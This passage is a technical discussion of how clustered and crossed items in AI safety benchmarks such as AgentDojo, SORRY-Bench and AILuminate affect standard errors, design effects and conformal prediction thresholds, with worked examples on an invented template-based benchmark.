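| AgentHarm | 110 base behaviours | 440 | Base behaviour |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 base instructions | 9,240 | Base instruction |
| AILuminate v1.0 | Prompts from three suppliers, some based on seeds | 24,000 | Seed, or the prompt itself if it has no seed |
| AgentDojo, first version | 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks | 629 | No single unit |

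These are upper limits on the number of independent units. For example, two base behaviours in AgentHarm may both involve forged documents, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the other.

### Repeated answers and shared graders

Developers often run each prompt several times because a model's answers vary, but the answers to one prompt are not independent of each other. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question and treating the question as the unit. Alternatively, the analyst can fit a mixed-effects model, which gives each prompt its own tendency to pass or fail. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits such a model to repeated runs of the same prompts under different conditions.

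Extra answers to each question help more when a model's answers to the same question vary a lot and its accuracy varies little between questions. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces its work on statistical models, compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but their accuracy varied widely between questions. When they judged whether logical statements were valid, they answered each question less consistently, and their accuracy varied less between questions. Repeated answers would therefore add more information on the logic task.

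The grader and the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model act as an agent, affect every item in a run, so adding items doesn't average out their effects. Ghosh and colleagues consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate's scores, ahead of the choice of prompts and the randomness of responses.

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports results from a benchmark that has since been superseded. An automatic grader flagged 4.8% of 560,170 responses from 13 models as unsafe. People then checked 660 flagged and 660 unflagged responses, and judged 302 of the flagged ones acceptable and 88 of the unflagged ones unsafe. If these error rates held for all the responses, about 15% would be unsafe, roughly three times the share the grader flagged. That estimate is probably too high, because the sample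 contained more responses from the less safe models. Still, the sampling error from 560,170 responses is tiny compared with the error from the grader.

An evaluator who wants to make a claim about more than one grader and one system prompt needs results from several of each. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) treats configurations such as prompt templates as the units and uses a small number of trials to estimate how much performance varies between them.

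### The design effect

The within-cluster correlation ρ measures how strongly the results of two items in one cluster agree. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. For pass-or-fail items in clusters of equal size,

ρ = (r − q) / (1 − q)

where q is the overall failure rate and r is the probability that an item fails given that another item in its cluster has failed.

Suppose that n items fall into independent clusters of m items each, and that each result has variance σ². Two results in one cluster then have covariance ρσ². The variance of the total is the sum of n variances and n(m−1) covariances, since each item has m−1 partners. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

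(σ²/n) × (1 + (m−1)ρ)

If the n items were independent, the variance of their average score would be σ²/n. When the items come in clusters of m, with correlation ρ between items in the same cluster, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (m−1)ρ, which is called the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would estimate the average equally well. If ρ is 1, the effective sample size is the number of clusters.

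In the invented benchmark, q is 3%. We estimate r by counting, for each failure, the failures among the other 19 variants of its template. Template A contributes 15 × 14 = 210, B contributes 10 × 9 = 90 and C contributes 5 × 4 = 20. The total is 320 out of 30 × 19 = 570 comparisons, so r is about 56%. This makes ρ about 0.55 and the design effect about 11.4. The 1,000 items therefore carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.54 to 1.82 percentage points.

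The estimate of ρ is rough because only three templates have failures. Without template A, ρ would be about 0.38 and the design effect about 8.

At the estimated correlation, writing more variants per template would barely raise the effective sample size, which can't exceed 50/ρ, or about 91. Five variants per template would already give 78. Spreading the 1,000 items over 100 templates, with ten variants each, would raise it to about 169.

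Design effects vary widely in practice. Miller's standard errors for Anthropic models imply the following values on three tests of general ability:

- about 9.3 on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions in 588 clusters
- about 3.5 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each
- about 1.2 on RACE-H, another reading-comprehension test

Both reading tests group several questions under one passage, but the grouping matters far more on DROP. An analyst therefore can't reuse one benchmark's value of ρ for another, even if their designs are similar.

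Repeated answers to a question follow the same formula, with the question as the cluster. In one of Miller's examples, the probability of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes ρ equal to 1/3. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third. More repeats can reduce it by at most two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

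All of this concerns averages. The design effect at a conformal threshold can differ, because it depends on how strongly items in the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of that threshold.

### How the target changes the interval

The interval for the same 970 passes depends on the target population. Each interval in the table is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, capped at 100%.

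| Target population | What would be new | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 1,000 items | The model's random choices | 0 if the model always answers the same way | 97% exactly |
| New variants of these 50 templates | Variants | 0.36 points | 96.3% to 97.7% |
| New templates of this kind | Templates and variants | 1.82 points | 93.4% to 100% |
| Real use | The requests and how often each occurs | Unknown | None from the benchmark alone |

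For new variants, the standard error depends only on the variation within each template. It assumes that the 20 variants are independent draws from all possible variants of their template. It is also somewhat too small, because the 47 templates without failures add nothing to it, even though 20 passes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%.

An interval for new templates also has to account for differences between templates. This makes it about five times as wide and puts its lower end below 95%. The interval is also only approximate. Its upper end was above 100% before it was cut off there, a sign that the normal approximation works poorly when three templates account for all the failures.

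The developer's published interval, 95.9% to 98.1%, is wrong for every row. It is wider than necessary for new variants and far too narrow for new templates. The developer's claim was about all requests of this general kind, so the row for new templates applies, and the data don't establish a pass rate above 95%.

NIST found that the usual formula also gives intervals that are too wide for a claim about a fixed set of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the formula's intervals for benchmark accuracy were much wider than those from a method that counted only the variation in the models' answers. For generalized accuracy, the usual formula was valid, and a mixed-effects model gave narrower intervals but required more assumptions.

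No formula can turn the benchmark result into an interval for the pass rate in real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* estimates that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in implied risk once the analyst accounts for how common harmful requests are.

### Clusters of different sizes

When every template has 20 variants, the average over items equals the average over templates. The two can differ when templates have different numbers of variants. If template A had 100 variants instead of 20 and the model still passed 25% of them, the model would fail 90 of 1,080 items. The average over items would drop from 97% to 91.7%, although the model had not changed. The average over templates would still be 97%.

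The developer should average over items if the number of variants of each template reflects how often that kind of request occurs in the target population. If the target gives every template equal weight, the developer should average the template pass rates. The developer should choose between them before seeing the results, to avoid being tempted to publish the higher average.

In BBQ, the number of examples per template ranges from 8 to 200, and depends partly on how many group labels fit the slots. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024) lists the totals by category. The category that combines race and gender has 15,960 examples and sexual orientation has 864, although each has 25 templates. An average over examples gives the combined category 27% of the weight and sexual orientation 1.5%, while an average over templates gives each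 7.7%. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a version for Bangladesh, avoids this unequal weighting of templates by expanding every template into exactly eight items.

The MLCommons v0.5 benchmark was even more uneven. Vidgen and colleagues built its 43,090 items by inserting 725 sentence fragments into templates. The hate category used only 100 fragments but produced 27,250 items, or 63% of the total, largely because they also substituted the names of many social groups. They graded each hazard category separately and took the lowest grade as the overall result, so the hate category's size did not give it extra weight.

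Unequal cluster sizes also increase the design effect for an average over items. In the formula, m becomes Σmᵢ²/n, where mᵢ is the size of cluster i. This is the average size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen item. With 100 variants of template A and 20 of each other template, this value is 27.4, while the ordinary average is 21.6 items per template.

### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, each item shares one component with some items and a different component with others. AgentDojo's Workspace environment, which simulates email, a calendar and cloud storage, pairs 40 user tasks with 6 injection tasks to make 240 items. Grouping the items by user task gives 40 clusters, but each contains the same six injection tasks. If one of these injection tasks is unusually effective, it raises the failure rate in all 40 clusters, so the clusters are not independent. Grouping by injection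 task has the same flaw, because each of the six clusters contains the same 40 user tasks.

Only grouping by environment keeps all related pairs together, but AgentDojo has four environments, which is too few clusters for a useful interval.

The design effect for a full grid needs two correlations. Let a be the number of user tasks and b the number of injection tasks. Let ρ₁ be the correlation between pairs that share a user task and ρ₂ the correlation between pairs that share an injection task. Pairs that share neither are assumed to be uncorrelated. Each pair then has b−1 partners with the same user task and a−1 with the same injection task, so the design effect is

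1 + (b−1)ρ₁ + (a−1)ρ₂

Suppose ρ₁ is 0.1 and ρ₂ is 0.2 in Workspace. The design effect is then 1 + 0.5 + 7.8 = 9.3, and the effective sample size is about 26. An analyst who clustered only by user task would leave out the 7.8 and get an effective sample size of 160. More user tasks would add little, because with six injection tasks the effective sample size can never exceed 6/0.2, or 30.

The target population again determines which terms belong in the formula. If the claim covers only these six injection tasks, they are fixed conditions, and clustering by user task is enough. If it covers new attacks, the small number of injection tasks is the main limit on what the developer can learn. SORRY-Bench has the same structure. It has 440 base instructions, but a claim about other ways of rewording a request is based on only 20 kinds of rewording.

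Running several attack texts on each pair makes the text a third factor in the results. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes count an attack as successful on a pair if any text in a collection works. This leaves one result per pair, but the claim is then about an attacker who can use the best text in the collection for each pair.

Analysts can estimate from the data how much each ingredient contributes to the variance in scores. *AI Cartography* (2026) divides the variance in benchmark scores among model architecture, benchmark, contributor, deployment and their interactions. This approach works poorly for an ingredient with only a few versions, such as the six injection tasks, because a variance is hard to estimate from six values.

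A cruder option is to keep only pairs that have no task in common. AgentDojo's first version allows at most 27 such pairs, one for each injection task. Keeping only these pairs, chosen at random before looking at the results, removes the overlap but discards 602 of the 629 results. Pairs from the same environment still share its tools and data, so the 27 results are independent only if the environments stay fixed.

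## What clustered items do to an ordinary conformal threshold

Suppose the developer of the invented benchmark replaces pass or fail with a harm rating. A second language model, the judge, rates each response from 0 (harmless) to 100, with enough decimal places that different templates almost never tie. The rating is the nonconformity score. With 1,000 ratings and a 95% target, the ordinary split conformal threshold is the 951st smallest rating, and the developer predicts that the next rating will be no higher.

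The next item comes from a new template, which the designers wrote in the same way as the first 50. This item is not exchangeable with the calibration items, because each of them shares a template with 19 others in the data and the new item shares its template with none. The rank argument behind split conformal prediction therefore fails. Average coverage usually stays close to the target, but the coverage from any one calibration set can be much further from it than if the items were independent.

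### Templates whose items are identical

In the extreme case, all 20 variants of a template get the same rating, so the 1,000 ratings contain only 50 distinct values. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives the exact distribution of calibration-conditional coverage for this case. With b clusters of m identical scores, the k-th smallest score overall is the ⌈k/m⌉-th smallest of b independent values, so coverage for an item from a new cluster follows the Beta(⌈k/m⌉, b+1−⌈k/m⌉) distribution.

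On the invented benchmark, 951/20 is 47.55, which rounds up to 48, so the threshold is the 48th smallest of the 50 template ratings. Its coverage follows a Beta(48, 3) distribution. The table compares this distribution with the one for independent items.

| | 1,000 independent items | 50 templates of 20 identical items |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of coverage | Beta(951, 50) | Beta(48, 3) |
| Mean | 95.0% | 94.1% |
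| Standard deviation | 0.7 points | 3.3 points |
| One calibration set in 20 gives coverage below | 93.8% | 87.9% |
| Chance of coverage below 90% | Less than one in a million | 11% |

Mean coverage falls by less than a percentage point, while its standard deviation becomes almost five times as large. The spread matters more to a developer, who calibrates only once. About one developer in nine would have a "95%" threshold that covers less than 90% of responses to new templates.

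The mean falls because the conformal formula counts the new item as one of 1,001 items, when it should count it as one of 51 templates. A developer who calibrated on one rating per template would use rank ⌈51 × 0.95⌉ = 49, which gives a mean of 96.1%. Rounding can also raise the mean. With a 90% target, the pooled rank is 901, which corresponds to the 46th template rating and gives a mean of 90.2%.

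Mean coverage can fall below 95% when there are few templates. If the 1,000 items came from ten templates of 100 identical variants each, the 951st smallest rating would be the largest of only ten distinct values. Mean coverage would be 10/11, or 90.9%, and one calibration set in 20 would give coverage below 74%. Calibrating on one rating per template would give an infinite threshold, because ten ratings are too few for an informative 95% prediction set, but pooling all 1,000 ratings gives a finite threshold that looks ordinary.

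Partial agreement within clusters also tends to have a small effect on mean coverage. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) calculated this effect for normally distributed scores in clusters of four, with a correlation of 0.79 within clusters and a 90% target. Compared with independent items, mean coverage was 0.68 percentage points lower with 25 clusters, 0.34 points lower with 50 and 0.17 points lower with 100. Doubling the number of clusters halves this shift but reduces the standard deviation of coverage only by a factor of about 1.4. With 50 clusters, the standard deviation is about 3.3 points, ten times the shift in the mean. Noonan also constructs clusters for which mean coverage rises slightly.

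### The variance of coverage

Real variants of a template seldom get identical ratings. Noonan derives a formula for the variance of coverage that allows any degree of agreement:

p(1−p) × [1 + (m−1)ρ_I(p)] / n

Here p is the target coverage, n is the number of calibration items and m is the number of items per cluster. The quantity ρ_I(p) is the correlation between two yes-or-no results in the same cluster, each recording whether an item's score is at or below the population's p-th quantile (the value that a fraction p of all scores do not exceed). If δ is the probability that both scores are at or below that quantile, then

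ρ_I(p) = (δ − p²) / (p(1−p)).

The formula follows from counting the calibration scores that fall within the lowest fraction t of the population, for any coverage level t. Coverage is at most t exactly when this count is at least k, because the k-th smallest score is then within that fraction. The uncertainty about coverage therefore comes from a count of yes-or-no results. At t = p, this count has variance np(1−p) if the items are independent. Clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m−1)ρ_I(p), just as it does for a count of passes, and dividing by n² gives the formula.

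The formula assumes that the clusters are independent, that all scores have the same continuous distribution and that the new item comes from a new cluster. It becomes accurate as the number of clusters grows while their size stays fixed. Noonan verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

When items are identical, ρ_I is 1, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.1 points on the invented benchmark, close to the exact value of 3.3. If ρ_I were 0.2, the standard deviation would be 1.5 points, still twice the value for independent items.

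The corresponding effective sample size describes how much coverage varies, but substituting it for n in the independent-sample formulas doesn't give a valid guarantee. Noonan gets a separate finite-sample guarantee by raising the rank enough to allow for any dependence within clusters. For a 95% target with 95% confidence and clusters of equal size, the corrected threshold is infinite unless there are more than 600 clusters. Other methods restore the average guarantee with far fewer clusters by changing how the threshold treats each cluster.

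### Why the correlation of the scores can mislead

The correlation between ratings within templates is the right number to use in the design effect for the average rating, but not for a threshold, which depends only on which side of it each rating falls.

Noonan shows the difference with clusters of two. In terms of harm ratings, the first variant's rating is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a fair coin decides whether the second variant gets the same rating or 100 minus that rating. The pairs given the same rating have a correlation of 1 and the others −1, so the correlation over all pairs is zero.

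With the threshold at 90, both ratings in a copied pair exceed it 10% of the time, and the ratings in a mirrored pair never both do. Overall, both ratings exceed it 5% of the time, compared with 1% for independent ratings. Therefore ρ_I = (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09 = 4/9, and the design effect is 13/9. An analyst who used the score correlation would see no need for a correction and miss a 44% increase in variance.

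If only 30% of pairs were copies, the score correlation would be −0.4. A correction based on that correlation would reduce the estimated variance by 40%, although the true variance is 22% larger than for independent items.

Substituting the score correlation into the formula can also overstate how much coverage varies. Noonan simulated 50 clusters of four, with a 90% target and normally distributed scores that had a correlation of 0.6. Over 20,000 repetitions, coverage had a standard deviation of 2.99 points. The formula predicted 2.97 points, and substituting the score correlation raised the prediction to 3.54.

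A similar mismatch appeared in SQuAD 2.0, a real reading-comprehension data set in which some questions have no answer. Noonan scored 11,873 questions by how strongly a model preferred "no answer" to its best answer, and grouped them by paragraph. The scores had an estimated within-paragraph correlation of about −0.003. When he recorded only whether each score was above the 90th percentile, the correlation was 0.064, far more than random grouping would usually produce. The 1,204 paragraphs come from only 35 articles, so they may not be independent of one another.

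### One data set, several effective sample sizes

Because ρ_I depends on p, a data set's effective sample size changes with the threshold. Noonan measured this on CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text for testing whether software can find names. He took the nonconformity score and the name-finding model from *PASC* (Kotte, 2026), a paper on conformal prediction for chains of language-processing models, and scored 14,041 sentences from 946 documents.

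He treated these sentences as the whole population and drew samples of about 1,000 from them, either by picking sentences independently or by picking whole documents until the next one would have taken the total above 1,000. He drew 4,000 samples with each method, computed the conformal threshold for each sample, and worked out the effective sample size from how much coverage varied.

| Target coverage | ρ_I | Effective size, separate sentences | Effective size, whole documents |
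|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.135 | 1,002 | 217 |
| 80% | 0.083 | 1,014 | 326 |
| 90% | 0.037 | 1,019 | 485 |
| 95% | 0.027 | 1,000 | 621 |

At the median, 1,000 sentences in whole documents were equivalent to about 217 independent ones. At the 95th percentile they were equivalent to about 621, so clustering raises the standard deviation of coverage only from 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points. Sentences from the same document tended to be similar in whether they were harder than average, but much less similar in whether they were among the hardest 5%.

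ρ_I doesn't always decline toward high thresholds. In the example of copied and mirrored pairs, it rises from 0.44 at a 90% target to 0.49 at 99%. It could also rise on a safety benchmark if a few templates reliably get past the model's refusals, because the highest harm ratings would then come from those same templates.

When documents differ in length, the estimates also depend on which estimator the analyst uses for ρ_I. The estimates in the table predicted the measured effective sizes to within 8%. Another standard estimator gave a ρ_I of 0.050 instead of 0.027 at the 95% target, which would put the effective size at 428. The formula also assumes that a cluster's size is unrelated to its scores, but at the two lower targets, longer documents had somewhat more sentences below the threshold.

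The second data set is larger and more strongly clustered. A team led by Park released it for calibrating process reward models, which rate the steps in another model's reasoning. It has 25,028 rows, each a partial solution to one of 500 questions. With a target coverage of about 89%, Noonan resampled whole questions 4,000 times and compared this with resampling single rows. The middle 90% of coverage values ranged from 87.6% to 90.5% when he resampled questions, but only from 88.8% to 89.4% when he resampled rows. The standard deviation of coverage was 4.46 times as large when he resampled questions, so the 25,028 rows had an effective sample size of about 1,300.

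These figures don't describe the coverage of the system Park's team built, because the team did not release the nonconformity score it used. Noonan substituted the estimated probability that a partial solution will succeed. This probability takes only nine values and is zero in 67% of the rows, so he added small random amounts to break the ties. Without these amounts, the standard deviation was only 1.09 times as large for whole questions as for single rows.

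The formula for unequal clusters overestimated the effect here, predicting a ratio of 5.55 when the actual ratio was 4.46. Its assumption about cluster size did not hold, because questions with more rows tended to have lower success probabilities. The choice of target mattered more than the clustering. Giving every question equal weight, instead of every row, lowered coverage from 89.1% to 84.1%.

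### Estimating the spread from one benchmark

A developer can estimate the variance of coverage without computing ρ_I. For templates of equal size, Noonan's method has three steps:

1. For each template j, count the ratings at or below the threshold. Call this count Xⱼ, and the average count X̄.
2. Compute v = Σ(Xⱼ − X̄)² / (m(b−1)), where b is the number of templates and m is the number of items in each.
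3. Divide v by n to estimate the variance of coverage.

On the invented benchmark, 49 ratings lie above the 951st. Suppose they include all 30 failures, which are in templates A, B and C. The estimated standard deviation of coverage is 1.8 points if the other 19 ratings come from 19 different templates, and 2.6 points if they all come from a fourth template. The pass-or-fail results are the same in both cases, so a developer who wants to know the spread of coverage at a 95% threshold has to look at the ratings.

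The estimate becomes reliable only as the number of templates grows, and in the second case four templates would supply nearly all the information. Noonan recommends resampling whole clusters and recalculating both the threshold and the counts to see how uncertain the estimate is. The result still describes the spread over possible calibration sets, so the developer can't use it to determine whether the threshold from this calibration set is too low.

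### Why shuffling the items doesn't test for clustering

Researchers often check conformal coverage by pooling the calibration and test scores, shuffling them and splitting them again many times. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends this because researchers with real data can't draw a fresh data set for every trial. If average coverage over the splits is close to the target, the code is probably correct.

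The check can't detect clustering, because shuffling makes the scores exchangeable whatever their source. The rank argument therefore applies to the shuffled list, so average coverage must be at or above the target. In effect, the test items are new draws from the same pool of templates, but the developer's claim is about templates outside that pool.

The spread of measured coverage over random splits is no more informative about clustering than the average. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the distribution of this coverage for independent data. But if no two scores are equal, coverage depends only on which ranks land in the calibration half, so the distribution is the same for every pool of a given size, however strongly its items are clustered.

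Suppose that the 20 ratings in each template of the invented benchmark differ only in the last decimal place. The developer repeatedly splits the 1,000 items into 500 for calibration and 500 for testing, with a 95% target:

| What the developer assigns at random | Mean coverage on the test half | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Single items | 95.0% | 1.4 points |
| Whole templates | 92.3% | 7.3 points |

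The first row would be the same if the 1,000 ratings were independent. Almost every template has variants in both halves, so the calibration set contains near-copies of nearly all the test items. Splitting by whole templates removes this overlap and reveals the problem. The second row overstates it somewhat, since each half has only 25 templates and the standard deviation includes noise from testing on so few. This check still covers only templates written in the same way as the original 50.

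Published work on language-model judges uses item-level splits. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language-model judge's output to construct conformal intervals meant to contain the average human rating of a text. They assumed exchangeability and randomly split the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, one of their data sets, in half 30 times. With a 90% target, one of their better methods covered between 89.4% and 90.9% of human ratings, depending on the judge and which quality it rated.

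Those 1,600 rated summaries cover only 100 news articles, each summarised by 16 models (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020, *SummEval*). After a random split, a test summary will nearly always have other summaries of the same article in the calibration set, typically about eight. The coverage that Sheng and colleagues report is therefore good evidence about more summaries of these articles. For new articles, coverage could vary more, by an amount that depends on how often summaries of the same article fall on the same side of the threshold.

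Kotte's paper reports both a check on shuffled scores and a result on the original test set, so readers can compare the two. For the name-finding stage, he pooled 1,000 calibration scores with 500 test scores and randomly re-split them 200 times.

| Target | Mean coverage over random splits | Coverage on the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.0% | 90.6% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 86.0% |
| 80% | 79.8% | 78.6% |

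The middle column supports the conclusion that the code computes the threshold correctly, which is narrower than Kotte's reading that it confirms the conformal method is valid. At the 95% target, the random splits had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the original result is more than three standard deviations below their mean. The original test scores evidently differ from a random selection of the pool.

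Noonan points out that this gap neither shows that clustering was the cause nor contradicts the marginal coverage guarantee. Kotte does not say whether he drew his calibration examples as sentences or as whole documents. Even if both sets consisted of whole documents, an effective size like the one Noonan measured at the 95th percentile would give measured coverage a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the 4.4-point shortfall would still be almost three standard deviations.

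Another possible explanation is that the calibration and test texts differ. Ramos and colleagues calculate that if prediction errors are normally distributed and the test errors are 10% more spread out than the calibration errors, 90% coverage falls by about three points. Shuffling would hide this difference too, because it mixes the two sets before coverage is measured.

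## Conformal prediction for items grouped by template

If the designers write a new template in the same way as the 50 old ones, it is exchangeable with them, even though an item from it isn't exchangeable with the 1,000 items of the invented benchmark. Conformal methods for grouped data require only that templates be exchangeable, which is a weaker assumption than exchangeable items. They restore the guarantee of average coverage for an item from a new template, and they can also predict a new template's overall pass rate.

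### Hierarchical exchangeability

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, define hierarchical exchangeability. Let cluster k have N_k items, and write its results as a list, Z̃_k = (Z_k,1, …, Z_k,N_k). With K old clusters and one new one, the data are hierarchically exchangeable if both of these changes leave the joint distribution the same:

- reordering the K+1 lists, with each list kept whole
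- reordering the items inside any one list, given its length

Results within a cluster can be correlated to any degree. The condition holds, for example, if the designers draw templates at random from a large population and then draw at random from all variants of each template. If every cluster has one item, the condition reduces to ordinary exchangeability.

The condition on items can fail when variants have fixed roles. In SORRY-Bench, each base instruction comes in the same 21 versions, and a Tamil translation may be riskier than a misspelling. Shuffling the versions of each instruction restores the condition, but the prediction then applies to a randomly chosen version of a new instruction. The condition on clusters fails if the designers write new templates to exploit weaknesses they found with the old ones.

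### The hierarchical threshold

Hierarchical conformal prediction, the method of Lee and colleagues, follows the steps of split conformal prediction but weights the scores by cluster. With K calibration clusters,

- each score in cluster k gets weight 1/((K+1)N_k)
- infinity gets weight 1/(K+1)

The threshold T is the smallest value for which the weights at or below it add up to at least 1−α. Each calibration cluster has a total weight of 1/(K+1), however many items it contains. The weight at infinity stands for the new cluster, whose scores are unknown.

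The proof first supposes that the analyst can also see every score in the new cluster. Each of the K+1 clusters gets weight 1/(K+1), split equally among its items, and q is the (1−α) quantile of the weighted scores. By definition, at least 1−α of the weight lies at or below q. Reordering clusters or items doesn't change q, so the new item is as likely to score at or below q as any other item in its cluster, and its cluster is no different on average from the others. The probability that the new item's score is at most q therefore equals the expected share of weight at or below q, which is at least 1−α. The real threshold T is computed with the new cluster's scores replaced by infinity. This can't lower the threshold, so coverage is still at least 1−α.

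If scores from different clusters never tie, coverage is also at most 1−α+2/(K+1). Half of the 2/(K+1) term comes from the weight that can fall exactly at the quantile, and the other half comes from the weight at infinity. With 50 templates and a 95% target, average coverage is between 95% and 98.9%.

All 50 templates in the invented benchmark can be used for calibration because the pass-or-fail score requires no fitted model. The 47 perfect templates add 47 to the sum of the template pass rates, and A, B and C add 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so the weight on passes is 48.5/51, or 0.951. This is above 0.95, so at α = 0.05 the set for an item from a new template is {pass}. At α = 0.04 the set is {pass, fail}, because the weight is below 0.96.

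The result at α = 0.05 is close. The prediction set would still be {pass} with 31 failures spread over these templates, but not with 32. Ordinary split conformal prediction allows up to 49.

Weighting by cluster matters more when clusters differ in size. If template A had 100 variants and the model still passed 25% of them, there would be 990 passes among 1,080 items. Ordinary split conformal would give passes a weight of 990/1081, about 0.916, and return the set {pass, fail}. The hierarchical weight on passes would still be 48.5/51. The guarantee covers an item drawn from a randomly chosen new template, so it suits a target population in which every template has equal weight.

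For the harm ratings, the hierarchical threshold is the 969th smallest of the 1,000 instead of the 951st, because 0.95 × 51 × 20 = 969. If all variants of a template get the same rating, the higher rank brings average coverage for a new template back above 95%. Most of the variation in coverage between calibration sets remains, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and about 28% of sets give less than 95%.

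The same theorem limits how far the ordinary threshold's average coverage can fall below 95%. The 951 lowest ratings have a total hierarchical weight of 951/1020, so under hierarchical exchangeability the ordinary "95%" threshold has average coverage of at least 93.2%. With ten templates of 100 variants each, this lower bound drops to 951/1100, or 86.5%, and the hierarchical threshold is infinite.

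### Four earlier methods

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, had already proposed four ways to predict an observation from a new group. The versions below use a single upper threshold, as in split conformal prediction.

**Pooling distributions.** The analyst finds the distribution of scores within each cluster, averages these distributions with equal weight, leaving out the weight at infinity, and takes the (1−α) quantile of the average. Dunn and colleagues proved that coverage approaches 1−α as the number of clusters grows. Lee and colleagues noticed that this method is hierarchical conformal prediction with a slightly larger α, so its coverage is at least (1−α)K/(K+1) for any number of clusters K. With 50 templates and a 95% target, coverage is at least 93.1%.

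**Double conformal.** When clusters have equal sizes, the analyst computes a conformal threshold at level 1−α/2 within each cluster, then treats those thresholds as scores and computes a conformal threshold from them at the same level. The two error rates add up to at most α. In practice, coverage is far above 1−α. The method is useless on the invented benchmark at α = 0.05. A 97.5% threshold within a template requires at least 39 variants and each template has 20, so the prediction set is always {pass, fail}.

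**Subsampling once** means picking one item at random from each cluster and discarding the rest. The chosen items are exchangeable with an item from a new cluster, so ordinary split conformal prediction is valid. But the prediction set depends on which items are drawn. With 50 templates, the set is {pass} if the subsample has at most one failure. The items drawn from templates A, B and C are failures with probability 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the chance of at most one failure is exactly 50%. Two developers with the same 1,000 results could therefore publish different sets.

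**Repeated subsampling.** The analyst draws many such subsamples and averages their p-values. Each subsample's p-value for "fail" is (failures + 1)/51, and the prediction set excludes "fail" if the average is at most 0.05. The expected average is 2.5/51, or 0.049, so with enough subsamples the set is {pass}. With only 100 subsamples, the set would be {pass, fail} about a quarter of the time.

Dunn and colleagues could guarantee only 1−2α coverage for repeated subsampling, because an average of valid p-values generally has to be doubled to remain valid. Lee and colleagues raised the guarantee to 1−α by showing that the method amounts to hierarchical conformal prediction on resampled clusters. The two thresholds converge as the number of subsamples grows.

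| Method, at α = 0.05 | Guaranteed average coverage | Set on the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 95% | {pass} |
| Pooling distributions | 93.1% | {pass} |
| Double conformal | 95% | {pass, fail} |
| Subsampling once | 95% | {pass} for half of all subsamples |
| Repeated subsampling, 100 draws | 95% | {pass} about three times in four |

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with an 80% target. They generated either 20 groups of 2 observations or 100 groups of 5, with observations correlated within each group. They fitted a regression model on half of the groups and used the other half for calibration, which left 10 or 50 calibration groups. The table gives averages over 500 trials.

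| Method | Coverage, 20 groups of 2 | Width | Coverage, 100 groups of 5 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 0.855 | 5.42 | 0.813 | 3.84 |
| Pooling | 0.766 | 4.36 | 0.795 | 3.69 |
| Double conformal | 0.894 | 5.75 | 0.963 | 6.34 |
| Subsampling once | 0.818 | 4.82 | 0.805 | 3.85 |

Pooling's coverage fell below the target with 10 calibration groups and nearly reached it with 50. The hierarchical method's coverage exceeded the target with 10 groups, where the weight at infinity is 1/11, and its intervals were wider. Using a single subsample came closest to the target with 10 groups, where its expected coverage is 9/11, or 0.818, because it uses the ninth of ten scores. With 50 groups, it matched the hierarchical method in average width, but its coverage varied about 1.8 times as much from trial to trial.

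Dunn and colleagues recommended pooling when approximate coverage is acceptable and repeated subsampling when a guarantee is necessary. Hierarchical conformal prediction now gives a guarantee without the random draws. Subsampling once still has the advantage that its guarantee doesn't require cluster sizes to be exchangeable. A benchmark might need this if its designers wrote extra variants of the templates that had fooled earlier models.

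A developer may instead want to predict the result for another variant of a template already in the benchmark. For this, Dunn and colleagues apply ordinary conformal prediction to that template's own results. Twenty variants are just enough for a 95% target, because 20/21 is about 0.952. Each of the 47 perfect templates therefore gives {pass}, while templates A, B and C give {pass, fail}.

### The pass rate of a new template

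Instead of predicting the result on one item, the developer can treat each template's pass rate as a single observation, which gives 50 exchangeable values. If the designers write a 51st template with 20 variants, the model's pass rate on all 20 is a future result, so ordinary split conformal prediction applies to it, with the failure rate as the nonconformity score.

For a 95% target, the rank is ⌈51 × 0.95⌉ = 49. The 49th smallest of the 50 failure rates is template B's 50%. The new template's pass rate is therefore at least 50% with probability at least 95%. Other targets give other bounds:

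| Guaranteed probability | New template's pass rate |
|---|---|
| 47/51 = 92.2% | 100% |
| 48/51 = 94.1% | At least 75% |
| 49/51 = 96.1% | At least 50% |
| 50/51 = 98.0% | At least 25% |
| 99% | No bound |

At 99% the rank would be 51, but there are only 50 values. The developer would need 99 templates to get an informative bound at that level. More variants of the existing templates wouldn't help.

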